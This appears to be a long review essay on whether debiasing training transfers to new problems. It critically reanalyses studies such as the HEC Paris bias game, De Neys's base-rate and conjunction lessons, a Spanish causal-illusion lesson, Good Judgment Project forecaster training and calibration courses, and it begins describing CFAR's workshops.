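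The 29 per cent figure appears in the abstract and discussion of the published article. It was already in the accepted manuscript, *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, and no correction seems to have followed. *Debiasing Your Decisions*, a summary by the journal's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, repeats it, as does the 2024 article by Sellier and colleagues. Creative Technologies, which sells the game, advertises a lower figure on its sales page, *MISSING*: a "19% improvement in real-world decision-making", apparently from this study. The arithmetic is right, but solving a case in class is hardly real-world decision-making.

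The mistake does not affect the test of significance (p = 0.022), but it matters for deciding whether the training is worthwhile. If the game caused the whole gap, about one in seven or eight players made a better choice because of it. Most players still chose to race. If students' inclination to race follows a bell curve, the gap is about 0.37 standard deviations, a little more than Abrami's average for critical-thinking courses. With groups of this size, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 25 points.

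### Students who chose their own dates

The students were not randomly assigned to sessions. Keener or better organised students may have signed up for the early sessions, and they may also be better at reading charts. The trained students scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test (2.44 out of 3, compared with 2.18), but they took it after the case, so the scores can't show whether they were more reflective to begin with or became so by playing the game.

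Sellier and colleagues reply with two analyses. The first adjusts for cognitive reflection, grades, gender, work experience and command of English, which barely changes the odds ratio, from 0.55 to 0.57. Also adjusting for scores on the GMAT, the business-school entrance test, makes the effect look larger, but scores were available for only 191 students. Neither reflection nor grades predicted who would race, so differences in them cannot explain much of the gap. The adjustments cannot correct for unmeasured traits, such as how seriously a student takes extra coursework.

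The second analysis is stronger. Even if early and late volunteers differ, students who played the day before the case should be much like students who played the day after, so the researchers compared people who played within one, two or three days of the case. Within three days, 48 per cent of the trained students raced, against 73 per cent of the untrained. The figures were 48 and 76 per cent within two days, and 50 and 86 per cent within one day. If selection explained the gap, the gap should have shrunk as the window narrowed, but it grew.

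But the groups in these windows are small. The published percentages and test statistics imply that the narrowest window had only 14 untrained students, 12 of whom raced. If two of those 12 had withdrawn, the share who raced would have been 71 per cent instead of 86. The three windows also include many of the same people, so they are not separate confirmations.

Narrowing the window also shortens the delay between the game and the test. The published figures make it possible to work out how the students did according to how long ago they had played:

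| When students played the game | Students | Chose to race |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 days before the case | 50 | 48% |
| 4 to 11 days before | 75 | 63% |
| 43 to 52 days before | 57 | 63% |
| After the case, or not at all | 108 | 72% |

The benefit is concentrated among students who had played in the previous three days. For the other 132 trained students, the gap is about 9 points, which is not significant on its own. The difference between the first row and the next two could be chance (p is about 0.07), but it would also fit if a recent lesson partly served as the reminder that Kahneman said the world does not provide. A student who spent 90 minutes on Tuesday learning to look for contrary evidence, in a course on managerial decisions, may well think of it when given a managerial decision on Thursday.

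Sellier and colleagues judged retention more favourably. They found no significant difference between the 125 students who had played up to 11 days before the case and the 57 who had played more than six weeks before. But the first group mixes very recent players with others, and the second is small. Also, because the sessions ran for only 20 days, nearly everyone in a class that took the case more than six weeks after its students had played must already have had the training. The untrained students used for comparison therefore probably came mostly from other classes, and the statistical models do not adjust for students' programmes.

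### What one decision can measure

Students made a single choice between two options, and the right one was also the cautious one. A game about how easily people go wrong might simply make students warier, so that they withdraw more often without having learned to look for contrary evidence. Sellier and colleagues considered this and found that trained students were less confident in their decisions. Adjusting for confidence left most of the effect in place, though it was only just significant (p = 0.047). Confidence is an imperfect measure of caution, however, since someone can be quite sure that the safe option is best. A second case in which the evidence favoured the bold choice would have separated the two explanations, because wary students would do worse on it and students who weighed the evidence would do better.

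The students also wrote down their reasons, and two coders who did not know who had played the game sorted these reasons into arguments for and against racing. Trained students gave an average of 1.45 arguments for racing, while untrained students gave 2.07. Trained students also gave slightly more arguments against it, 1.23 compared with 1.08, but this difference could be due to chance. The researchers concluded that the game worked by reducing the search for confirming evidence.

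These reasons are weak evidence about how the students reached their decisions. The students wrote them after choosing, as Sellier and colleagues acknowledge, and people who have decided to race will naturally list reasons for racing. The arguments predict the choice almost perfectly in the statistical model, which suggests that they mostly restate it. The coders also rated how far each student had taken the temperature into account. The trained students scored no higher, although the link between cold and engine failure was the crucial fact in the case. The researchers took this to mean that both groups had read the case with equal care. It also makes it less likely that the trained students withdrew because they had compared the charts.

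After the case, 225 of the students filled in questionnaires on the game's other two biases. Trained students scored 0.50 standard deviations lower on the bias blind spot and 0.63 lower on the fundamental attribution error. Unlike the Pittsburgh experiments, this test compared players with people who had not yet played. These results suggest that the improvement was not all due to practice on the tests. The blind-spot questionnaire is close to a self-report measure, though. It asks people how biased they are compared with others, and players who have just learned that everyone is biased may rate themselves as more biased without their judgment improving.

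On Barnett and Ceci's scheme, the racing case is far from the game in subject and in form, since the students read a case with charts and had to make one overall decision. It is nearer in other respects, because both took place at the same university as part of the students' education, and nothing depended on the answer except perhaps a teacher's opinion.

### Replication and interests

One later review of debiasing research counted the HEC experiment as the only real transfer study. No independent replication seems to exist, and Sellier and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their findings were "limited to a single field experiment". They had not registered their analysis plan in advance, which left them free to choose the exclusions, adjustments and windows after seeing the data. The p-value was 0.022, so a few different choices could have made the result non-significant.

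The researchers declared no conflicts of interest, and the HEC Foundation paid for the study. But Morewedge had helped design the game, and the article thanks Korris and Carl Symborski of Leidos, whose companies built it. Korris and Symborski also co-authored the 2015 experiments, and Creative Technologies now sells the game to businesses and universities. These ties don't make the results wrong, but people with a stake in the game's success produced nearly all of the evidence for it. The exception is the trial by Johns Hopkins and MITRE, which measured only test scores.

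Sellier and colleagues put the racing case and all of their data online, so anyone can check the calculations. The game is proprietary, so a team that wants to repeat the experiment needs the makers' cooperation or a licence. A school could draw the session dates by lot, leave at least a month before the test, and use several cases, including some where the bold choice is right. It would need about 200 students in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in Paris.

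## Short explanations of single reasoning errors

The detective games took an hour or more to cover three biases. Wim De Neys, a psychologist at Université Paris Cité, and his colleagues explain one reasoning error in a few minutes and then test people on the same kind of problem.

De Neys's group wanted to know what such training changes. Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and most assumed that debiasing training teaches people to stop and correct their first hunch. That would be little help to someone with no time to stop. The group thought a good explanation might change the hunch itself.

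### 996 businessmen and 4 firemen

In 2022 the group gave 101 people, recruited online, problems like this one: A study contains 996 businessmen and 4 firemen. Person K, drawn at random from the study, is brave. Is K more likely to be a businessman or a fireman?

Many people answer "fireman". Suppose 90 per cent of firemen are brave but only 30 per cent of businessmen are. The study then contains about 4 brave firemen and 299 brave businessmen, so the probability that K is a businessman is almost 99 per cent. Bravery would have to be 249 times as common among firemen as among businessmen for the two answers to be equally likely.

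The researchers asked for two answers to each problem. Participants read which groups the study contained, had two seconds to memorise a grid with four crosses, and then read that K was brave. When the numbers appeared, they had three seconds to choose. Remembering the grid under time pressure leaves little capacity for calculation, so this fast answer should reflect a hunch. They then answered the same problem again with no time limit. The researchers discarded the 16 per cent of trials in which people missed the deadline or forgot the grid.

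Between the first and second sets of problems, everyone solved three more of the same type. Half of the participants, chosen at random, read a short explanation after each problem. It gave the right answer and the tempting wrong one, and explained that some businessmen are also brave and that the study in the problem has far more businessmen.

| Correct answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, trained | 27% | 75% |
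| Fast, controls | 40% | 46% |
| Considered, trained | 54% | 86% |
| Considered, controls | 60% | 70% |

Fast answers improved by 48 points in the trained group and 6 in the control group, and considered answers improved by 33 and 11 points, respectively. The training effect was about 1.1 standard deviations of the starting scores for fast answers and 0.5 for considered ones. Most of the gain came from people who now got the problem right at once, and corrections of a wrong first answer became rarer.

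Trained people did not improve measurably more than controls on other types of problem. Some of these problems asked, for example, what place you are in after passing the car in fifth place. (The answer is fifth, though many people say fourth.) Others tested the conjunction rule, that two things together cannot be more probable than one of them alone. Trained people also did not improve more than controls on neutral base-rate problems, in which the description fits both groups equally well, such as a "young" person drawn from 4 boys and 996 girls. Most people solve those anyway when they have time, so there may have been little room to improve. Each person saw only two problems of other types before the training and two after it, so the study could have missed a small transfer effect.

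Almost everyone still chose the larger group when it also fitted the description, so the trained people had not simply learned to distrust their first thought. But they may have learned to pick the bigger group rather than to apply the base-rate principle. The larger group always made up at least 99.5 per cent of the study, so picking it gave the right answer every time. With 600 businessmen and 400 firemen, and the same rates of bravery as before, the study would contain 180 brave businessmen and 360 brave firemen, and K would probably be a fireman. A problem like that would have shown whether people were weighing both kinds of evidence or only following the larger number. When asked to explain their last answer, 35 of the 40 trained people who had got it right gave a sound reason, though they had just read three model explanations.

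### Two months later

The group repeated the experiment with the conjunction rule and 100 new people. In one problem, participants read that Emery, 30, studied robotics and likes artificial intelligence, and judged whether he was more likely to be a cashier, or a cashier and a computer hacker. The first is more likely, because every cashier who hacks is also a cashier. Before training, only about one in twenty of the trained group's considered answers was right. After training, their considered answers improved by 58 points and their fast answers by 44, compared with 4 and 3 for the controls. About a third of the trained group still got most problems wrong. Again, there was no gain on other types of problem, which this time included base rates.

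Two months later, the researchers invited the trained participants back and tested them on new problems before giving them any reminder. Of the 50 people trained on base rates 34 returned, as did 41 of the 46 trained on conjunctions. The table shows the correct answers of those who returned:

| | Before training | Straight after | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates, fast | 28.2% | 76.5% | 58.8% |
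| Base rates, considered | 52.9% | 87.0% | 80.6% |
| Conjunctions, fast | 13.5% | 63.0% | 42.7% |
| Conjunctions, considered | 4.6% | 62.9% | 34.4% |

People kept between half and four-fifths of their gains, which is good retention for a lesson of under five minutes. But the researchers did not retest the controls, whose considered answers on base rates had already improved by 11 points from practice alone. The conjunction results are safer because practice had hardly helped there. The fast conjunction scores still need some caution, because each problem offered four options and the researchers counted both options without an "and" as correct, so a pure guess was right half the time.

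After this retest, a second round of explanations brought people back to the level they had reached two months earlier, but no higher. In *Boosting debiasing*, a 2024 study with 120 adults, the group instead held two training sessions within one week, covering base rates, conjunctions and the bat-and-ball problem. (A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents, not 10.) The second session raised scores further, and by its end almost everyone had benefited. The effects were still there two months later. Repetition therefore seems to help mainly by reaching people who were unconvinced or confused after the first explanation.

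### Later work from the group

The effect has replicated well. Boissin, Caparos and colleagues had already found it with the bat-and-ball problem in *From bias to sound intuiting* (2021). In *Adieu Bias* (2024), Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues tested 147 French volunteers on all three problem types. Fast answers improved by 45 points with training and 6 without it, and considered answers improved by 33 points with training and 1 without it.

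That study may also show some transfer. The volunteers finished one problem type before starting the next, so by the second and third types the trained group had already read explanations of other errors. Averaged over the three types, their considered answers before each lesson were 51.5 per cent correct, compared with 42.8 per cent for the controls. By a simple test, a gap this large would occur about 4 per cent of the time if the groups did not really differ. The gap could still be due to chance differences between the groups, and the researchers did not analyse it as transfer.

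Other studies varied how people received the explanation. *Examining the role of deliberation in de-bias training* (2024) reports that people improved more when they had more time and attention available during the training. Better intuitive answers after training therefore seem to depend partly on careful thought during it. *Boosting Debiasing*, a 2024 conference poster by Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues, reports that animated videos also improved both fast and considered answers, and that the gains lasted two months.

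In *Can we train better medical intuition?*, Franiatte, De Neys and Boissin (2026) propose using the method with hospital doctors, who often decide under time pressure. The article argues that short training could give doctors reliable intuitions and reduce diagnostic errors, but it is a review and does not test the training on clinicians. Doctors also aren't given the base rate along with a patient's symptoms, as people are in textbook problems, and in the group's own experiments, people trained on one textbook problem did no better on another.

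The group had replied to this kind of objection in 2022. It argued that if a lesson takes less than five minutes and needs no teacher, it does not matter much that it works for only one error, because people can be taught many such lessons. But someone who has learned twenty of them would still have to notice which one applies.

### Teaching ten errors at once

Aczel and colleagues came closest to testing whether many errors can be taught together. One trained group compared stories for six of the ten biases and only heard a presentation on the other four. The other group did the reverse. When students compared stories, they also recalled times they had made the error and planned how to avoid it. They spent roughly 20 to 30 minutes on each bias, several times as long as De Neys's participants did.

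The training had no significant effect on framing, anchoring, overconfidence, sunk costs or outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out. Its one benefit after four weeks was on a combined score for four questions about statistical principles (p = 0.02). Students who had compared stories did better on these questions than untrained controls. Students who had only heard the presentation scored in between, and their scores were not reliably different from either group's. The researchers ran six such tests, so even if the training had done nothing, the chance of at least one result this strong would have been about one in nine.

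The test was also crude, with one multiple-choice question for each bias and 30 to 60 seconds to answer it. It could easily have missed a modest improvement in avoiding, say, sunk costs. The study therefore doesn't show that the other lessons failed completely, but it makes it unlikely that a single session on ten errors produces month-long gains like those in the Paris experiments.

### A ring with special powers

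A school lesson about one error did better over a longer delay. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* (Martínez, Matute and colleagues, 2024) tested a lesson meant to reduce causal illusions, in which people believe that one thing causes another when the two are unrelated. The study included 1,668 Spanish pupils, mostly aged 13 to 15, in 40 schools, and randomly assigned whole classes to the lesson or to an astronomy workshop.

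The instructors began by giving the pupils metal rings, which they falsely said were made of a new material that improved physical and mental performance. The pupils solved a maze and played a memory game while wearing the rings. Two volunteers then did balance and flexibility exercises, first without the ring and then with it. Afterwards 90 per cent of the class thought that the ring worked at least a little.

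The instructors then revealed that the ring did nothing and explained what was wrong with the tests. Nobody had tried the maze without the ring, and in the exercises the volunteers had already warmed up by the time they put it on. The pupils also discussed a cold remedy, which seems to work because most colds clear up anyway, and a fertilizer tested on plants in rainy Bilbao but compared with untreated plants in the Sahara.

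In the test, each pupil played a doctor with 40 patients. Pupils chose whether to give each patient a drug, saw whether the patient recovered, and then rated the drug from 0 to 100. Three-quarters of patients recovered whether or not they got the drug, so the correct rating was 0. A second drug did work, raising the recovery rate from 12.5 to 75 per cent.

The trained pupils rated the useless drug lower than the control classes did. They also gave it to fewer patients, 53 per cent compared with 66 per cent, so they saw more of what happened without it. Both groups rated the working drug about equally, so the lesson had not just made pupils sceptical of everything. The racing case in Paris had no check for general scepticism.

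Six months later, the researchers tested 353 pupils, of whom 257 had taken the lesson and 96 came from other classes in the same schools. In this test, the pupils played scientists of the future who injected evil aliens to make them harmless. The trained pupils again gave the ineffective injection lower ratings than the others did, and about half of the original effect remained.

Martínez and colleagues report effects of d = 0.48 straight after the lesson and d = 0.27 six months later, but these figures match the rank-biserial correlation, which compares every trained pupil with every control, and are not in standard deviations. The first test had 837 × 823 = 688,851 such pairs. By the published test statistic, the trained pupil gave the lower rating in 74 per cent of them, counting ties as half, and subtracting the other 26 per cent gives 0.48. If ratings follow a bell curve, the effect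 is about 0.9 standard deviations at first and 0.5 after six months, so the lesson was more effective than the paper suggests.

The follow-up is weaker evidence than the first test. Only 10 of the 40 schools took part, and the comparison classes had never seen this kind of task, whereas the trained pupils had done one six months before and then been told what it was about. The trained pupils had also drifted back towards the usual habit in their sampling, giving the injection to 60 per cent of the aliens, against 66 per cent for the comparison classes. The gap had shrunk from 13 points to 5.

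The change from drugs to aliens is also smaller than it looks, because the task kept the same structure, with a series of cases, a choice whether to treat each one and a rating at the end. The result is good evidence that pupils can remember a principle for six months and apply it to a new subject, but much weaker evidence that they would think of it when an advertisement or a friend recommends a remedy.

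### Using logic only when asked

Training can also fail to change a closely related judgment within the same few minutes. Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025), in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, taught Australian students which "if" arguments are valid. One such argument is "If John is hungry, then he has eaten too little; John has eaten too little; therefore John is hungry." The conclusion does not follow, since he may have eaten too little without being hungry. Untrained people tend to accept it anyway, apparently because its parts match. If the conclusion is instead that John is full, they reject it, although that argument is equally invalid.

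Before and after the lesson, the students judged a mix of arguments. They had to say whether the conclusion followed when "Logic" appeared on the screen, and whether it fitted what they knew about the world when "Belief" appeared. The researchers measured how much more often students accepted invalid arguments with matching parts than those without.

In the first experiment, with 202 students, training cut this gap on the logic questions from 81 to 50 points. The second, with 130 students, used simpler arguments and made students who scored below 90 per cent on a quiz repeat the lesson, up to three times in all. The gap fell from 93 to 21 points. The gap on the belief questions did not change reliably in either experiment, and if anything it grew slightly in the second.

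This shows that the students' new skill depended on the question they thought they were answering. It isn't quite a failure to transfer, because the belief questions told students to ignore logic. Ghasemi and colleagues conclude that what looks like an intuitive grasp of logic comes mostly from surface matching. That raises a doubt about the fast answers in De Neys's experiments, because quickly choosing the larger group could be a surface habit too.

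### What separates the results

The number of examples does not explain much of the difference in results. De Neys's participants read three explanations and improved greatly, whereas Aczel's students spent far longer on each error and mostly did not improve. Variety may matter more. De Neys's three explanations were almost identical, while the Spanish pupils saw the same mistake in examples about a ring, a cold remedy and a fertilizer, and later avoided it in a problem about aliens. But variety is not enough, since Aczel's students also compared varied stories.

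Test format explains some of the contrast. In Paris, people answered several problems in a familiar layout minutes after the explanation, and had no reason to doubt which lesson applied. Aczel's students were tested after four weeks, with one question on each of ten lessons, and had to recall which lesson applied. Delay alone cannot account for their weak results, because the Paris gains lasted two months and the Spanish gains lasted six. Ghasemi's experiments had no delay, and whether students used what they had learned depended on a single word on the screen.

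The results best fit the view that training transfers between problems with the same structure. Wherever training clearly worked, the same reasoning step solved the lesson and the test, and the gains in Paris did not extend to problems that needed a different step. Yet base-rate and conjunction problems can both be solved by imagining the whole group and counting the people who fit each answer: brave businessmen and brave firemen, or cashiers and cashiers who hack. The explanations for each problem described this counting, but people who had read one set did not use it on the other type of problem. De Neys's group acknowledged that its 2022 training was not designed for transfer and did not use the kind of analogies that helped people with the tumour puzzle.

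## Probability training for forecasters

De Neys's participants solved puzzles designed to expose one particular error. Forecasting is a broader test of reasoning, because the questions are about real events and nobody knows the answers until later. In 2011 IARPA, the agency that paid for the detective games, started a four-year tournament in which five university-based teams competed to forecast world events. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, and tested reasoning training on its forecasters by random assignment.

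Forecasters gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for about three months on average, and they could revise their estimates until a question closed.

### The Brier score

The tournament used the Brier score, which measures how far the stated probabilities were from what happened. For a yes-or-no question, the answer that came true counts as 1 and the other as 0, and the score is the sum of the squared differences between these numbers and their forecasts. Someone who gave Berlusconi a 90 per cent chance of leaving scored (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02, since he did leave. Had he stayed, the score would have been (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. The best score is 0, the worst is 2, and a 50 per cent forecast scores 0.5 either way.

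Forecasters can expect the best score if they report what they believe. If you think an event has a 70 per cent chance and say so, your expected score is 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. If you exaggerate and say 90 per cent, it is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1.62 = 0.50, which is worse.

A good score takes two skills, calibration and resolution. Calibration means that the events you call 80 per cent likely happen about 80 per cent of the time. Resolution means that you give different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't. Suppose five of ten events happen. A forecaster who says 50 per cent every time is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, and scores 0.5. Another forecaster says 80 per cent for five events, of which four happen, and 20 per cent for the other five, of which one happens. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but has more resolution, and scores a better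 0.32.

### What the training taught

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the tournament's first two seasons. Forecasters needed at least a bachelor's degree and were mostly American men. The project randomly assigned 1,593 of them to nine groups, one for each combination of training and way of working. They worked alone, alone but able to see others' forecasts, or in teams of up to 25. They received no training, training in imagining a wider range of scenarios, or probability training, which covered base rates, averaging several estimates, and common errors such as overconfidence. Each training module took about 45 minutes, and forecasters could reread it throughout the season.

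A question from September 2011 shows how the base-rate advice worked. Forecasters had to estimate the chance of a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20 per cent, the share of past four-month periods with such a clash, and lowered their estimates as time passed. (At that rate, the chance for the last month alone is 1 − 0.8^(1/4), or about 5 per cent.) On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Their reasoning was probably no worse, but when a rare event happens, people who rightly called it unlikely get bad scores, so researchers have to average over many questions.

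The project revised the training every year but kept it under an hour. From the third season, it taught ten principles under the acronym CHAMPS KNOW. In the fourth season, when trained forecasters explained a forecast, they could tick the principles they had used. The table gives the average error of those forecasts, adjusted for question difficulty.

| Principle | Average error |
|---|---|
| **C**omparison classes (how often similar things have happened) | 0.17 |
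| **H**unt for the right information | 0.38 |
| **A**djust and update forecasts when appropriate | 0.44 |
| **M**athematical and statistical models | 0.26 |
| **P**ost-mortem analysis of earlier forecasts | 1.04 |
| **S**elect the right level of effort for each question | 0.26 |
| **K**now the power players and their preferences | 0.36 |
| **N**orms and protocols of institutions | 0.44 |
| **O**ther perspectives | 0.63 |
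| **W**ildcards, accidents and other surprises | 0.40 |
| Trained, no principle ticked | 0.37 |
| Untrained | 0.49 |

Using comparison classes was the only principle associated with significantly better forecasts. Post-mortems and considering other perspectives were associated with worse ones, though people usually do a post-mortem because a forecast has already gone wrong. The other political principles made no measurable difference. Forecasters chose which principles to use, so those who used comparison classes may have been better forecasters to begin with. Trained forecasters who ticked no principles did slightly better than those who ticked at least one.

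### The gain in each season

The project's researchers later compared trained and untrained forecasters over all four seasons. The effect sizes below are calculated from their published averages and test statistics.

| Season | Untrained: Brier score (people) | Trained: Brier score (people) | Improvement | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (119) | 10% | 0.46 |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 (194) | 0.34 (205) | 12% | 0.60 |
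| 2013–14 | 0.34 (116) | 0.32 (97) | 6% | 0.32 |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 (131) | 0.35 (102) | 7% | 0.29 |

In the first season, scenario training did about as well as probability training, with an improvement of 11 per cent.

This analysis counted only people who had answered more than 30 questions in a season. In three of the four seasons, fewer trained than untrained people qualified, so the less committed may have dropped out of the trained groups more often, which would make the training look more effective than it was. Mellers and colleagues kept nearly everyone in their analysis of the first two seasons. Their test statistics imply a gain of about 0.3 standard deviations in each season, but the analysis also included teams, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Some of their untrained forecasters in the second season had taken scenario training the year before, which would make that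 season's gain look smaller than it was.

The 45-minute training's effect of 0.3 is about average for the critical-thinking courses in Abrami's meta-analysis, most of which took far longer. The trained forecasters were still ahead at the end of each season, which lasted eight to eleven months. This is better evidence of lasting benefit than most debiasing studies provide, but it is not quite a test of retention, because forecasters kept using the skill and could look the lesson up again.

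### Practice and feedback

The researchers expected the people who practised most to benefit most from training, but found no sign of this. Trained forecasters did revise their estimates more often in the first season, making 1.58 forecasts per question compared with 1.35 for untrained forecasters, and people who revised more were more accurate. Extra revision seemed to explain a small part of the training's benefit in the first and third seasons, but not in the second or fourth. The researchers didn't assign anyone to revise more, so frequent revisers may have been more accurate because they were keener or had more time.

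All forecasters could see their own Brier score and a leaderboard of the best forecasters. Both trained and untrained forecasters improved during a season, but untrained people who returned for another season did no better than untrained newcomers, and in the second season both groups scored 0.39. A year of seeing their scores therefore did not seem to give people a lasting advantage on its own. Every group received scores, so the project could not test whether the training would work without them, as it would have to in conceptual research, where questions seldom resolve.

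### Teams and superforecasters

Training was the smallest of the three things that Mellers and colleagues tested. After the first season they put the top 2 per cent, 60 people whom they called superforecasters, into five elite teams. These are the average Brier scores from the second season, by when people made the forecast, for questions that stayed open at least a month:

| Second season | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
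|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Overall, teamwork improved forecasts by about 0.5 standard deviations that season. Training helped throughout the life of a question for people who worked alone, but only in the middle for teams. Team members may already have been correcting each other's errors.

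The superforecasters did far better than anyone else and did not regress to the mean, so their first season was not just luck. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. The project put all its best forecasters in elite teams and had no equally good forecasters working alone for comparison, so it is unclear how much of their success came from the teams rather than from their own ability.

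The larger gains reported from the Good Judgment Project do not measure what 45 minutes of teaching does for one person, though people sometimes credit the training with them. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* collects figures from Tetlock, including that teams were 23 per cent more accurate than individuals and that superforecaster teams beat prediction markets, where people bet on events, by 15 to 30 per cent. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* calls the popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30 per cent a misconception, because the figure comes from the project's best method for combining many people's forecasts.

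*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) followed 743 participants over two years and lists cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness among the main predictors of accuracy, alongside training and working in teams. In the four-season analysis, training, ability, motivation and frequency of revision together explained only 10 to 20 per cent of the differences between forecasters.

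### A reanalysis from 2026

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, returned to the tournament data to test whether the training had changed how people reasoned. They used a language model to score forecasters' written explanations for 60 patterns, such as using past data or relying on gut feeling, and compared 214 trained and 199 untrained newcomers from the last three seasons. The trained group's explanations were longer (43 words on average against 29) and contained more of what the module had taught, including statistical reasoning, even after adjusting for length. But the trained forecasters were no more accurate (d = 0.01).

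With groups of this size, the true effect could plausibly be between about −0.18 and 0.20, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of 0.3. In the earlier four-season analysis, trained newcomers were 10, 3 and 7 per cent more accurate than untrained newcomers in these three seasons. None of these gains was significant alone, but combined they amount to about 0.27 standard deviations.

The two analyses drew on the same experiment, so the difference must come from whom they counted and how they scored accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues used only yes-or-no questions and explanations of at least ten words. Training made people write more, so the ten-word minimum may have let in more weak forecasters from the trained group than from the untrained one. The earlier analysis's 30-question minimum may have had the opposite effect. Karvetski works for Good Judgment Inc, which sells forecasting courses,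 and so had no obvious interest in finding that training did nothing.

If the newer result is right, people can learn to reason in the recommended way without becoming more accurate. Across all forecasters, those whose explanations scored well on the 60 patterns were more accurate (a correlation of 0.51). Good forecasters may use base rates because they already understand the question well enough to pick a sensible comparison, which a short lesson cannot teach. Human readers are also poor judges of which explanations accompany accurate forecasts. Their ratings depended heavily on length, which was almost unrelated to accuracy.

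### Courses in calibration

Some courses teach only calibration, using many quick questions with immediate feedback. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a commercial course of three to four hours on 70 Canadian analysts. The analysts took six practice tests and, after each one, saw how their confidence compared with their results. They also learned to assume that their answer was wrong and think of reasons why.

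Analysts answered two kinds of question about city populations before and after the course. For the first, they gave a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the true figure. Their ranges were much too narrow before the course, which improved them by about one standard deviation. For the second, they judged statements true or false and said how confident they were. They were underconfident before the course, and it made them more so. Across the tests before and after the course, they were right on about 78 per cent of these true-or-false questions but only about 66 per cent confident.

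Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had mainly taught people to be less confident, which helps only those who are overconfident. There was no control group, but practice on the test is unlikely to explain why performance improved on one task and worsened on the other. If they had used only the first task, the course would have looked very successful.

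Untrained forecasters in the Good Judgment Project were also overconfident, so training could have improved their calibration just by lowering their confidence. But Mellers and colleagues found that training also improved resolution, which is how well forecasts distinguish events that happen from events that don't. Moving every forecast closer to 50 per cent would not improve resolution, so in those two seasons the training seems to have done more than lower people's confidence.

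A shorter course may also transfer to a new subject. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* describes a tournament in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of general calibration training, which did not cover football, modestly reduced overconfidence and improved Brier scores. The study compared students matched on background characteristics, and the researchers urged caution because the effect was small.

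### Beyond forecasting

On Barnett and Ceci's scheme, the transfer in the tournament was far in subject and time, since a lesson on base rates helped with questions about elections, missile tests and wars months later. It was near in other ways, because forecasters did the task they had trained for, on the same website, and knew that their reasoning was being tested.

AI assistants can also improve people's forecasts. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger and Park, 2024) tested two language-model assistants, one that followed good forecasting practice and one that was deliberately overconfident and ignored base rates. Excluding one unusual question, the first raised accuracy by 41 per cent and the second by 29 per cent, compared with a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Since even the overconfident assistant helped, much of the gain probably came from the model's knowledge or from having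 a second opinion. The experiment measured the forecasts people made while using an assistant, so it does not show whether they learned to reason better themselves.

*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports the closest test of reasoning outside forecasting, in which superforecasters, regular forecasters and undergraduates answered textbook problems. In one problem, the first jar holds 10 chocolate-chip and 30 plain cookies, and the second holds 20 of each. Fred picks a jar at random and draws a plain cookie. The chance that it came from the first jar is 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5) = 60 per cent. Of the superforecasters, 55 per cent got this right, compared with 28 per cent of each of the other groups. Superforecasters were also better at choosing the most informative medical test.

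The study shows that people who forecast well tend to reason well on other tasks, but it doesn't show that training is the reason. The superforecasters had been selected for accuracy and had then worked in elite teams, whereas the regular forecasters in the comparison had worked alone and without training. Isolating the effect of training would have required giving the same problems to ordinary forecasters from the trained and untrained groups.

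## The Center for Applied Rationality's workshops

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian nonprofit, began running workshops in 2012 to help people form truer beliefs, plan better, change their habits and work on what mattered to them. The Good Judgment Project could measure its training because it scored every forecast, but no single score covers all of CFAR's aims. Most of the evidence about the workshops is self-reported by participants.

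CFAR grew out of the community around LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. Between 2012 and 2020 it ran about 60 retreats of four days or more, usually charging $3,900 per person. CFAR counts about 1,900 attendances over its history, including repeat visits.

### What happens at a workshop

Participants arrive on a Wednesday evening and leave on Sunday night or Monday morning. According to CFAR, about 25 guests stay in a shared venue with a dozen staff and volunteers. They have about eight hours of classes a day, mostly in groups of eight, and keep talking over meals and into the evening. Instructors teach most of the techniques in the first two days, and participants then apply them to problems from their own lives. In one exercise they take turns as "hero" and "sidekick", and the sidekick spends ten minutes helping with whatever the hero wants to work on.

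The workshops teach trigger-action plans, which psychologists call implementation intentions. These plans specify when to act, which a general resolution to exercise more does not. Someone might plan, "When I hang up my coat after work, I will put on my running shoes." Someone who has learned about base rates could similarly plan to ask, whenever an argument strikes them as convincing, how often arguments of that kind turn out to be right. Kahneman complained that the world doesn't provide cues, and a trigger-action plan is an attempt to create one. It still depends on noticing the trigger, and feeling convinced is harder to notice than hanging up a coat.

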